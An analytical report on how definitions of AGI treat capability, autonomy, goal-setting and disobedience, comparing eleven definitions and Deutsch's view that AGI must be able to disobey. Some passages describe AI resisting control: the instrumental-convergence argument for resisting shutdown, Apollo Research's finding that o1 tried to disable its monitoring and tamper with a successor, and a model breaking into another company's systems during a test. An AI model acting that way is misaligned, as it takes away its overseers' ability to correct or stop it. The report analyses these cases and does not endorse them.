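# Definitions of AGI that include disobedience, and how they affect judgements of AI risk

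## Capability, autonomy, will and disobedience as separate properties

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) provisionally means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that AGI has no agreed definition, even though influential AI companies name it as their aim. People disagree, for example, about whether AGI needs a will. Some define it purely by what a system can do. Many others, including some experts, imagine a very capable machine that also wants things for itself, enough to refuse orders or turn on the people who give them.

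In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) describes every computer program to date as a "Totally Obedient Moron" and wants AGI to be the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". An AGI in his sense can learn to win at chess and can also decide not to. By this definition, an AI that does as it is told is not an AGI, however well it performs. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that rogue AI isn't real, partly because of the same obedience. Gyges writes that AI "pretty much does what people tell it to do", and adds that people can unplug the machines.

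Deutsch and Gyges both ask whether a machine has a mind of its own, Deutsch to judge whether it is intelligent and Gyges to judge whether it is a threat. Deutsch therefore finds no general intelligence in an obedient machine, and Gyges finds little danger in one. They would probably agree on little else, since Deutsch thinks AGIs could be as dangerous as humans and Gyges says outright that AI does not turn evil by getting smarter.

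### The basic terms

Capability is how well a system performs a task, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. A pocket calculator is more capable at long division than any accountant, but it has almost no generality. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains tax forms and adapts recipes is fairly general.

Autonomy has two meanings, which Totschnig distinguishes in *Fully autonomous AI*. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, a machine's ability to choose its actions without human guidance in pursuit of a purpose that somebody else has fixed. A self-driving car has this kind of autonomy because it chooses its lane and when to brake, while the passenger chooses the destination. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, goal autonomy, which is the ability to choose or revise one's own final goals. Kant described it as the capacity to "give oneself the law". A law student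 who drops out to become a baker is exercising goal autonomy. People who talk about a machine having its "own will" normally mean goal autonomy.

Even technical documents differ on whether autonomy includes changing one's own goals. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), ties autonomy to a system's ability to modify its own "intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. *Risk Sources* itself defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human supervision. A robot vacuum that cleans a flat while the owner is out meets this definition but not the ISO one. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes calling machines "independent" to avoid the confusion, because it holds that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will.

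Obedience means doing what the instruction says, as the system interprets it. A printer that prints 500 copies because someone typed an extra zero is obedient. Disobedience means refusing, evading or resisting an order from someone entitled to instruct the system. A cash machine that rejects a thief's guess at the PIN is not disobedient, because the thief is not entitled to instruct it.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses a familiar example of disobedience, the guide dog, as a model for machines. If the handler tells the dog to go forward and it sees a car coming, it stays put. Trainers teach guide dogs to do this, so the refusal is a safety mechanism, not defiance.

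Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without disobeying anyone. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The factory could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Engineers call it specification gaming when a system meets a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

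Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, can also occur without disobedience. Wiener worried partly that a machine might act too fast for its owner to follow, so that the owner would not know when to turn it off until it was too late.

### From doing a task to resisting control

Put in order of how alarming they sound, the properties make a list of five:

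1. The system can do the task.
2. It can do the task unsupervised.
3. It chooses its own goals.
4. It can refuse an instruction.
5. It resists people who try to correct it or switch it off.

Each property in the list requires something that the one before it does not supply, and some of the later ones can occur without the earlier ones. The list is misleading because its order suggests that each property is a step towards the next.

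An agent's capability is separate from its autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper describes one imaginary agent at several levels of autonomy, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps when called. Two levels up, the agent plans and carries out the research, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over. Under this definition, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it has to ask before every action, while an agent that can only run calculations has high autonomy if it runs them in the background all day without supervision.

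Capability and autonomy are separate properties, but they are not completely independent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The reason is that people cannot sensibly leave a system alone with a hard task it keeps getting wrong. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats autonomy as a separate dimension from performance and generality. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, higher capability makes more autonomous uses of a system possible but does not determine which one people choose. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out a similar rule for organisations, under which an assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy they allow it but does not decide it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*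 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) observes that higher levels of autonomy come only with less frequent or weaker direction from outside. This loss of oversight is a source of risk whether or not the system has a will.

Choosing one's own goals goes well beyond working unsupervised, and most writers on long-term AI risk have thought that machines would never do it. As Totschnig describes their argument, an agent rates each possible action by how well it expects the action to serve its final goal. Replacing that goal would serve it badly, so the agent would never choose to do so, however intelligent it became. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal. He claims only that this is possible in principle.

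In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that the argument fails, but for a more practical reason. The argument works only if the agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly, and no agent can. A real agent might do something that changes its goal without foreseeing the change.

Dennis also doubts that the line between means and ends is as sharp as Totschnig needs. Suppose a machine's fixed goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough, then moves on to another project. Its final goal never changes, yet many lay people would call it fully autonomous. This seems right, and it makes goal autonomy hard to recognise from the outside. But it doesn't show that goal autonomy follows from operational autonomy. Dennis herself wrote in 2020 that the field had no widely agreed mechanism by which a system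 could derive a new final goal.

An agent can have its own goals without having the power to refuse. A conscript may have private ambitions and march anyway. An agent might also freely choose the goal of doing what people ask. Refusal also does not require goals of one's own. An overloaded lift does not move when a passenger presses the button, and a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb because its developers trained it to.

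Mirsky's scale of machine autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, reflects this. The guide dog's refusal to cross is at level 2. A machine can revise its goals only at level 5, where disobedience would mean rejecting the whole mission. At level 0, intentional disobedience is impossible, although a machine that misreads an instruction can look rebellious to a bystander.

In Mirsky's account, refusal requires understanding. A guide robot has to hold a standing goal (keep the handler safe), interpret the command, infer the plan behind it, check that plan against the goal, and then propose an alternative, ask for clarification or override the command. Every stage requires comprehension and judgement, but the standing goal can come entirely from the designer.

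Refusing an instruction is also very different from resisting control, which means trying to stop people from deciding what happens next. A guide dog that won't step into the road still lets its handler take off the harness. A machine might resist control without having chosen its own goal. If an agent would avoid changing its final goal because the change would serve that goal badly, it has the same reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching the agent off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims. The argument starts from a fixed goal and doesn't require the machine to have a will of its own, though whether actual systems reason this way is a separate question.

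What a system can do is also distinct from what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) calls these tendencies "propensities" and excludes them from its list of ten cognitive faculties, which includes planning, reasoning and the inhibition of impulses. Evaluators have to measure propensities separately, including a system's appetite for risk and its alignment with human values. A perfect score on all ten faculties would therefore not show whether the system ever refuses anything.

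### Capability set against obedience

There are examples of every combination of capability and obedience, as we would expect if the two vary separately. The table uses "disobedient" to mean only "not doing as told", since a thermostat doesn't understand instructions and so can't defy them.

| | Obedient | Disobedient |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | A factory arm that repeats its programmed motions even when the part is missing | A thermostat that goes on heating after somebody turns it down |
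| High capability | An expert system that designs whatever poison its reckless owner orders | A self-driving car that breaks its set speed limit to get a sick passenger to hospital |

The factory arm and the speeding car are Mirsky's examples. Greater capability raises the stakes whether or not a system obeys. The faulty thermostat will usually do no worse than give its owner a bad night's sleep, but the expert system, a program that works at a specialist's level in one field, could kill a great many people while carrying out every order exactly. Franzen (2026) has this sort of case in mind when he says, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that he fears people who use AI against other people more than he fears AI itself. The car disobeys, and most passengers would be glad that it did. The film machine that locks its makers out of the control room belongs in the same cell of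 the table, so knowing that a system is capable and disobedient is not enough to tell whether anyone should worry.

Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the internal systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) describes the model as behaving exactly as its makers designed it to. Gyges says of such cases that people had told the AI to hack into things and it hacked into the wrong ones. If that is correct, the model carried out the intrusion without disobeying and belongs on the obedient side of the table.

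### Two inferences that bundling invites

People who think capability, autonomy and will always occur together tend to assume the others when they see one. They may infer that a capable system is rebellious, or that an obedient one is safe. A variant of the second inference is that an obedient system is not really intelligent.

The debate over whether intelligent machines would stay obedient dates back to at least 1960, when *Science* published two opposing views. Norbert Wiener compared the machine to a slave whose master wants him to be both clever and docile, and concluded that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As machines improved, he thought, their dominance over people came nearer. Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts-playing program at IBM, disagreed that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History),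 and any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's. Samuel's claim is about where intentions come from, and it doesn't establish that machines are safe. Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory has no will either, yet it could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that a truly general intelligence would step back and question a command that had become absurd. It concludes that an AI that destructively keeps following such a command is showing the limits of its generality and should not be called "rogue". The paper does not conclude that such systems are harmless, but a reader who remembers only that they are neither rogue nor truly general could easily conclude that they are.

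Technical writers also group these properties together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts agents that act "on intrinsic motivation" at the top of its autonomy scale, with humans and AGI as examples. It argues that an AI at that level can count as AGI because that much autonomy requires a high degree of intelligence. But cats also act on intrinsic motivation, so this kind of autonomy doesn't require the intelligence expected of AGI.

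Deutsch can still reasonably include disobedience in his definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that mixes description with a judgement about what is worth having, so every definition of AGI involves a choice of values. But a conclusion drawn under one definition can mislead when it is applied under another. "There is no AGI yet" may be true if AGI has to be able to rebel, but it is then no evidence about whether existing systems can do the things that people fear from a highly capable machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the terms people use influence how they think about these systems.

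Individual writers who make one of these inferences are easy to find. The rest of this report examines the evidence on who else makes them, why, and whether doing so changes how much danger they see in AI.

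## What researchers, companies and institutions put into their definitions of AGI

Most people who build and study AI don't define AGI as Deutsch does, so their definitions give the public little reason to expect it to be rebellious. The best-known definitions set a level of ability, and about half also require the system to work without supervision. Hardly any mention a machine that picks its own goals or refuses orders.

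Computer scientists took up the term "artificial general intelligence" in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they felt that their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue could not play draughts or write a letter. These researchers wanted to get back to machines with broad, humanlike abilities, so they used "general" to mean the opposite of "narrow", and the word did not imply disobedience.

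### Definitions that set only a level of ability

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a warning about future arms races. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems did not have to be conscious or have any other ability that their job did not require.

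Gubrud worried about how governments would use AGI. He imagined AI running weapons production by machines that copy themselves, perhaps as often as every fifteen minutes. A country that fell one doubling behind would face an enemy with about twice its forces, so each side would feel pressure to build first and strike first. His paper, which contains the earliest known definition of AGI, is about a catastrophic danger that doesn't depend on machines disobeying anyone.

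Ten years later Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to define intelligence precisely enough for mathematics. In words, it is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

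The formula is still useful here because it lets the agent choose its actions but not what earns rewards, which the environment determines. If the agent lost interest in the reward and did something else, its score would fall. By this measure, a machine like Deutsch's AGI, which could win at chess but decided not to, would be less intelligent than one that always played to win.

Legg and another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, had by then popularised the term AGI among computer scientists. Morris and colleagues report that the two defined it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. It also includes nothing about where the machine's goals come from.

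Legg is a co-author of that later paper too, which comes from Google DeepMind and compares nine earlier definitions before offering its own. Its first principle is that a definition of AGI should cover what a system can do and not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. The level that best matches older ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI". A system reaches it by doing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. (For English writing, for example, the comparison is with people who can read and write English.)

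The DeepMind paper has a separate six-step scale for autonomy, which runs from a person doing everything to "fully autonomous AI". Morris and colleagues write that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". Even their top step has little to do with rebellion, because they assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. They also count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that a general system needs, so by their standard a machine that never checked with anyone would be less general.

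In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They draw on the psychology of human intelligence testing to divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10% of an overall score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The ten abilities do not include having a will, and one of the smaller test items rewards a kind of obedience, because the system has to remember a user's rules and corrections and keep applying them without a reminder.

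The same paper gives a separate name, "Self-Sustaining AI", to a system that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system could arrive before or after AGI. They consider self-defence important even though they leave it out of their definition of AGI. Hendrycks's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro, who have both warned about machines that protect themselves. The separate names let the group worry about a self-sustaining machine even if its abilities fall well short of a well-educated adult's.

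A definition without autonomy makes it easier to conclude that AGI has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). One obvious objection is that these systems wait for a prompt and do not form their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that this is a real difference from people, but reply that autonomy is "not constitutive of intelligence".

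Many readers will hesitate at this, since forming a goal and acting on it feels like part of being intelligent. That may be because we have never met an adult who could discuss any subject yet wanted nothing, so we have little practice imagining intelligence without goals.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that the *Nature* comment succeeds only by changing what AGI has historically meant. His main complaint is about ability, since he thinks good performance on individual tasks, many of them well known, is weak evidence of intelligence as a whole. He may be right about that, but the charge of redefinition is wrong about autonomy, because neither Gubrud in 1997 nor Legg and Goertzel a few years later required a machine to have its own goals. Marcus's own definition, which the DeepMind paper quotes, is about flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability,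 and doesn't require such goals either.

### Definitions that mention autonomy

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain what "autonomous" means. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since described AGI more loosely. Scientific American quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of it as "a moment in time".

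Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, prefers the term "artificial capable intelligence" and has proposed a test for it, in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million over several months. To pass, an AI would need a great deal of operational autonomy, since nobody could approve every email and purchase, but no goal autonomy, because the tester has chosen the goal. Morris and colleagues worry that aiming only at profit could cause alignment problems, in which case the AI would do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

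Other writers list autonomy as one of several features of AGI. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), which compares chatbots with human education benchmarks, includes "making decisions and taking actions without human intervention" among AGI's key characteristics. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives autonomy a numerical score, which helps to decide a system's level on the way to AGI. The bottom level is office software that repeats a fixed script. It scores at least 0.95 for autonomy on that script, although a small change to the task makes it fail. Such software is not thought to have a will, so autonomy here can only mean working without help.

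Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, distinguishes AGI from superintelligence by who sets its goals. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, on the United Nations website, describes AGI as similar to the human capacity for solving new problems, with goals that "are set by humans". It can search for information worldwide, telephone and interview people, and rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. Superintelligence begins when the system "sets its own goals and strategies independent of human awareness or understanding". Glenn thinks this could follow AGI almost at once, after some years, or never.

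This gives the term "superintelligence" the same problem as "AGI". Morris and colleagues at DeepMind use it to mean a general system that outperforms every human. A machine that did so while taking all its goals from people would be a superintelligence by their definition but an AGI by Glenn's. Glenn does not treat human-set goals as a guarantee of safety, since he suggests that developers should make an AGI unable to disable its own off-switch.

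*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025), a law journal article about governance, comes closest to the popular picture of AGI. Doker expects AGI to have "broad autonomy", suggests that it may be able to choose its own end goal, and warns that it might resist being switched off.

### Eleven definitions compared

The table starts with the definitions that require the least autonomy. "Not required" means a system could meet the definition without having the property.

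| Definition | Capability threshold | Operational autonomy | Goal autonomy | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Chen and colleagues | Human-level intelligence "by reasonable standards" | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not required; has its own scale | Not required | Not required |
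| Legg and Goertzel | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Gubrud | "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | Not explicitly required | Not required | Not required |
| Legg and Hutter | "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Required | Not required; rewards come from outside | Not required |
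| Suleyman | Turns $100,000 into $1 million in several months | Required | Not required; the tester sets the goal | Not required |
| Glenn | "human capacity for novel problem-solving and reasoning" | Required in practice | No: "goals are set by humans" | Not required |
| *Have We Reached AGI?* | A wide range of tasks, with abilities like a human's | Required: "without human intervention" | Unclear | Not required |
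| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" | Required: "highly autonomous" | Unclear | Not required |
| Doker | Matches or surpasses people across diverse domains | Required: "broad autonomy" | Possible: "determine its own finish line" | Possible: "resist shutdown attempts" |

Six of the eleven definitions require operational autonomy. None clearly requires goal autonomy, and none requires the power to refuse, which makes Deutsch's definition unusual. These definitions are prominent or instructive rather than a random sample, so the proportions shouldn't be taken as a measure of expert opinion. But anyone who says that AGI by definition has a will of its own disagrees with most of the people who popularized the term.

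### Unsupervised or self-willed?

Most of the difficulty is in the "unclear" cells. An employer who advertises for a "highly autonomous" accountant wants someone who can close the books without supervision, not someone who decides that the company should be in another line of business. OpenAI's charter makes sense if "autonomous" is read this way, since a system that needed constant help would not replace much labour. But the charter doesn't specify this meaning, and a philosopher could fairly read "autonomous" as self-governing.

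*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) grades five families of AGI definition, using one example of each, on whether they make clear if autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. Only DeepMind's levels of AGI get the top mark. The popular idea that AGI is whatever beats humans at cognitive tasks gets the lowest, because it doesn't mention goal-setting. OpenAI's charter, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills all get a middle mark.

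The definition that opens with "highly autonomous" gets only a middle mark because the criterion is about setting goals, and readers of the charter have to infer what kind of autonomy is meant from the idea of replacing a worker. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that other people need to test it, so the exact marks deserve some caution, but the underlying complaint is easy to check by reading the definitions.

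Adding "full" to "autonomous" doesn't make the term clearer. Mirsky uses "full autonomy" in the names of two neighbouring levels on one scale. At the lower level, a machine acts on its own all the time, but a human can still override it. At the higher level, it has full autonomy in all conditions. A reader who sees the phrase in a headline can't tell which level the writer means.

Doker's article, for example, moves from one meaning of autonomy to the other. It begins by contrasting AGI with narrow AI, which depends on people's prompts, so "broad autonomy" seems at first to mean operational autonomy, the ability to work without prompting. Later, Doker writes that AGI differs from every other technology because it may choose its own purpose, and that it might resist shutdown as a threat to its "autonomy or objectives". Doker hedges these claims with "may" and "might", and they could all turn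 out to be true, but a system's ability to work without prompts is no evidence that it will choose its own purpose. A delivery robot can work without a driver and still go only where it is sent. In a footnote, Doker actually treats setting one's own goals as a mark of superintelligence, much as Glenn does.

The article's evidence also supports less than it might appear to. Doker cites Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases and to tamper with a successor model in 2%. This is worrying, but the testers had told o1 to achieve a goal at all costs, so the results show a model resisting control while pursuing a goal it was given. They are evidence that resistance doesn't require goal autonomy, which is a good reason to distinguish the two.

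People who read "autonomous" as "self-willed" may think AI companies are openly trying to build a machine that will defy them. Doker's article shows that a careful writer can move between the two meanings, but it doesn't show how many readers do the same.

### The values behind the definitions

More careful wording would not produce a single correct definition of AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sorted definitions of AGI by their assumptions and found that writers often present a choice of values as a technical matter. These values also conflict, and the paper calls for a wider range of people to have a say in them. As Aguilera Briones describes this position, people who disagree about AGI often disagree about which abilities matter and which futures are worth building, and better test results won't settle those questions.

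The definitions in the table contain many such choices. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a clear economic value. A parent's skill at calming a frightened child may not have one either. Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten of their abilities equal weight, and concede that other weightings would be reasonable and that their examples are not culturally neutral. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions that range from flexible intelligence of roughly human reliability to an AI that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, so a system could meet the first definition and fall far short of the second.

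Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this kind of test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. A profit test would also make a machine's will irrelevant, since an advertising system that did exactly what its owners wanted could qualify if it made enough profit.

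Whether to include autonomy in a definition of AGI is also a choice of this kind. A company that wants to replace labour has an obvious reason to value machines that need no supervision, but not machines that choose their own work. Deutsch admires independent thought and includes disobedience in his definition. Neither is making a factual mistake. Whether a particular machine has a property such as autonomy or disobedience is a factual question, which we can answer only by examining the machine.

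### Classifying three imagined results

Imagined cases help show which judgements depend on ability and which on autonomy. In one, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture with an AI's help. She guides the approach at the start, and the AI does most of the work near the end.

Suppose also that another AI's developers give it a well-known problem in computer science and leave it alone until it finds a much faster algorithm.

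Finally, suppose a research company gives both AIs tasks from its everyday work and grades the results by hand, and neither AI meets the standard the company expects of its staff.

If a definition of AGI sets only a level of ability, the mathematician's help with the proof matters little, except as evidence of what the AI could have done alone, and breadth matters far more. Morris and colleagues base a system's level on its minimum performance across most cognitive tasks, so one spectacular proof doesn't raise it. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, as superhuman but narrow.

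The company's test would give more direct evidence of an AI's level, but it wouldn't be conclusive. An AI could do worse than the company's specialists and still do better than the median skilled adult, which is all that Competent AGI requires. Failing the test would be evidence that the AI hasn't reached the higher levels, at least for this kind of research.

A proof like this wouldn't have raised GPT-5's mathematics score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their mathematics tests go up to calculus and are worth 10% of the total, and GPT-5 already had the full 10% in 2025. A better long-term memory would raise its total score. Chen and colleagues, who declared in February 2026 that human-level intelligence had been achieved, wouldn't require either the proof or the algorithm.

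An AI that could prove a famous conjecture but not do a day's work at the research company would be hard to classify as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead proposes five levels of generality, which seems a better fit. This disagreement over classification is still about ability, and a machine's will is irrelevant to it.

The two mathematical results do differ in how much autonomy the AI has. On the DeepMind scale, work on the proof starts at about "AI as a Collaborator", where person and machine work as equals, and ends nearer "AI as an Expert", where the machine leads and the person offers guidance. The AI that finds the algorithm is at the top level, "AI as an Agent", at least while it works on that problem.

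OpenAI's charter sets conditions on both ability and autonomy. The algorithm would be better evidence of a "highly autonomous" system than the proof would, if that phrase means unsupervised. But mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, and an AI that fails the company's test does not outperform good staff at ordinary research. A reader of the charter could therefore say that AI is not yet AGI because it lacks the required ability, without deciding what "autonomous" means.

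None of these results would be evidence of goal autonomy, and neither would more theorems. An AI that finds an algorithm without human input may not have chosen to look for one or been free to decline. Because people chose the problems, both AIs would meet Glenn's condition that humans set an AGI's goals, even if they were far better than human mathematicians. Someone who insists that an AGI must have its own goals could accept the proof and the algorithm, ignore the company's test and still deny that either system is an AGI.

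## The argument that a general intelligence must be able to disobey

Few of the best-known definitions of AGI mention disobedience, but some philosophers and scientists think they should. They argue that a machine that cannot choose its own goals cannot be generally intelligent, however many problems it solves. Deutsch, who goes furthest, thinks a general intelligence must also be free to refuse. His argument builds on a much older suspicion that a machine that only follows orders isn't thinking.

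### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a longer extract on MacTutor's *Ada Lovelace* page, she adds that its job was to help people by "making available what we are already acquainted with".

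Alan Turing (1950) took this as an objection to the idea that machines could think, and gave several replies. He suggested that a person's original work may also grow out of what a teacher taught them. He said that machines often surprised him, because a person can know the rules without knowing everything that follows from them. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

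Turing's main hope was for machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to insist that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He supposed that a machine acts intelligently when it strays from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation, though only a little, so that it doesn't act at random or get stuck repeating itself.

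Turing was contrasting learning with ordinary calculation here, where the programmer tries to know the machine's state at every moment. He wasn't recommending machines that ignore orders, though the passage sounds like an early version of Deutsch's view. His learning machine can surprise its teacher and still obey, and in the same part of the paper he explains how to teach it to obey orders. He argues that rewards and punishments carry very little information, so a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The teacher should therefore also give orders in a language. If the machine accepts that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine starts its homework.

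### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch borrows his account of thinking from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. The argument in Deutsch's essay has four steps:

1. Thinking is the creation of explanations. Even copying a neighbour who cuts a groove in some wood and puts dry kindling in it requires a guess about what he is trying to do. A method that only adjusts the odds between existing guesses cannot produce a new one.
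2. A thinker has to be free to revise its objectives. Nobody has a criterion that picks out true explanations in advance, so the search for them has no fixed target. Objectives are ideas like any others, and the thinker creates and improves them along the way.
3. A program with a fixed criterion of success lacks this freedom.
4. An AGI is therefore the opposite of a "Totally Obedient Moron", and giving today's programs more and more preset functions will not add up to one.

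The ability to disobey follows from the second step, because a machine that can revise any objective can revise the objective of obeying.

He illustrates the third step with chess. Since Turing's first design for a chess program in 1948, he writes, every improvement has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI might give up a winning position because another line of play looked more interesting, invent a new game, or refuse to show that it could play at all. A chess engine can't have such ideas because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

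The second step seems to me the weakest, or at least the one that most needs an argument. Research does involve changing objectives, but a researcher may change one objective in order to serve another. A chemist who sets out to make a strong glue may notice that one of her failures would be good for bookmarks, and start working on that instead. Her goal throughout may have been to make something her employer could sell. For disobedience to follow, Deutsch needs every objective to be open to revision, including the one at the top, and he can't establish this by showing that thinkers often change their minds about the lower ones.

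His own account of human history is also a problem for his argument. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of creativity, but their cultures trained them to be unable to deviate from tradition, so that they had in effect "been reduced to AIs". He infers this from how little they invented, so it is a conjecture. If he is right, these people could not disobey, yet they could think, because they needed creative guessing to learn their language and culture. That is a reason to expect an obedient general intelligence to be a poor inventor, but not a reason to think one is impossible.

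### Why Deutsch thinks nobody can train a machine to disobey

Deutsch asks how anyone could test for disobedience. He imagines it as a compulsory school subject with daily lessons and an exam at the end of term, where pupils would presumably get extra credit for not turning up. A pupil who skips the exam to earn the credit is doing what the school wants. In an interview with Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch called programming somebody to be disobedient "inherently impossible".

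By "disobedience", Deutsch means something closer to goal autonomy than to refusal. A guide dog that refuses a dangerous command is doing what its trainers wanted, so it wouldn't count as disobedient in his sense and doesn't refute the argument. A chatbot that declines to give bomb-making instructions because its developers trained it to wouldn't count either, and neither would a machine that resisted shutdown to finish an assigned task. People who cite such incidents as signs of approaching AGI are using a different idea of disobedience.

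Deutsch concludes that developers who want an AGI will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. But he shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one, which may explain why he has since accepted something much like a test. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch spoke publicly with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem.

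Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks we can tell from people's stories that they are general intelligences, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He would presumably not be convinced by a theory of quantum gravity from a machine that had merely been given the problem.

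Windows Central, in its report on the exchange, objects that such a model might still be bad at many other things. The model's story may also be unreliable, because a language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem that somebody in fact assigned to it. To know whether the choice was its own, we would need a record of what people had asked it to do and what they had trained it to prefer, and we could not get either from the theory itself.

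### Personhood, slavery and rebellion

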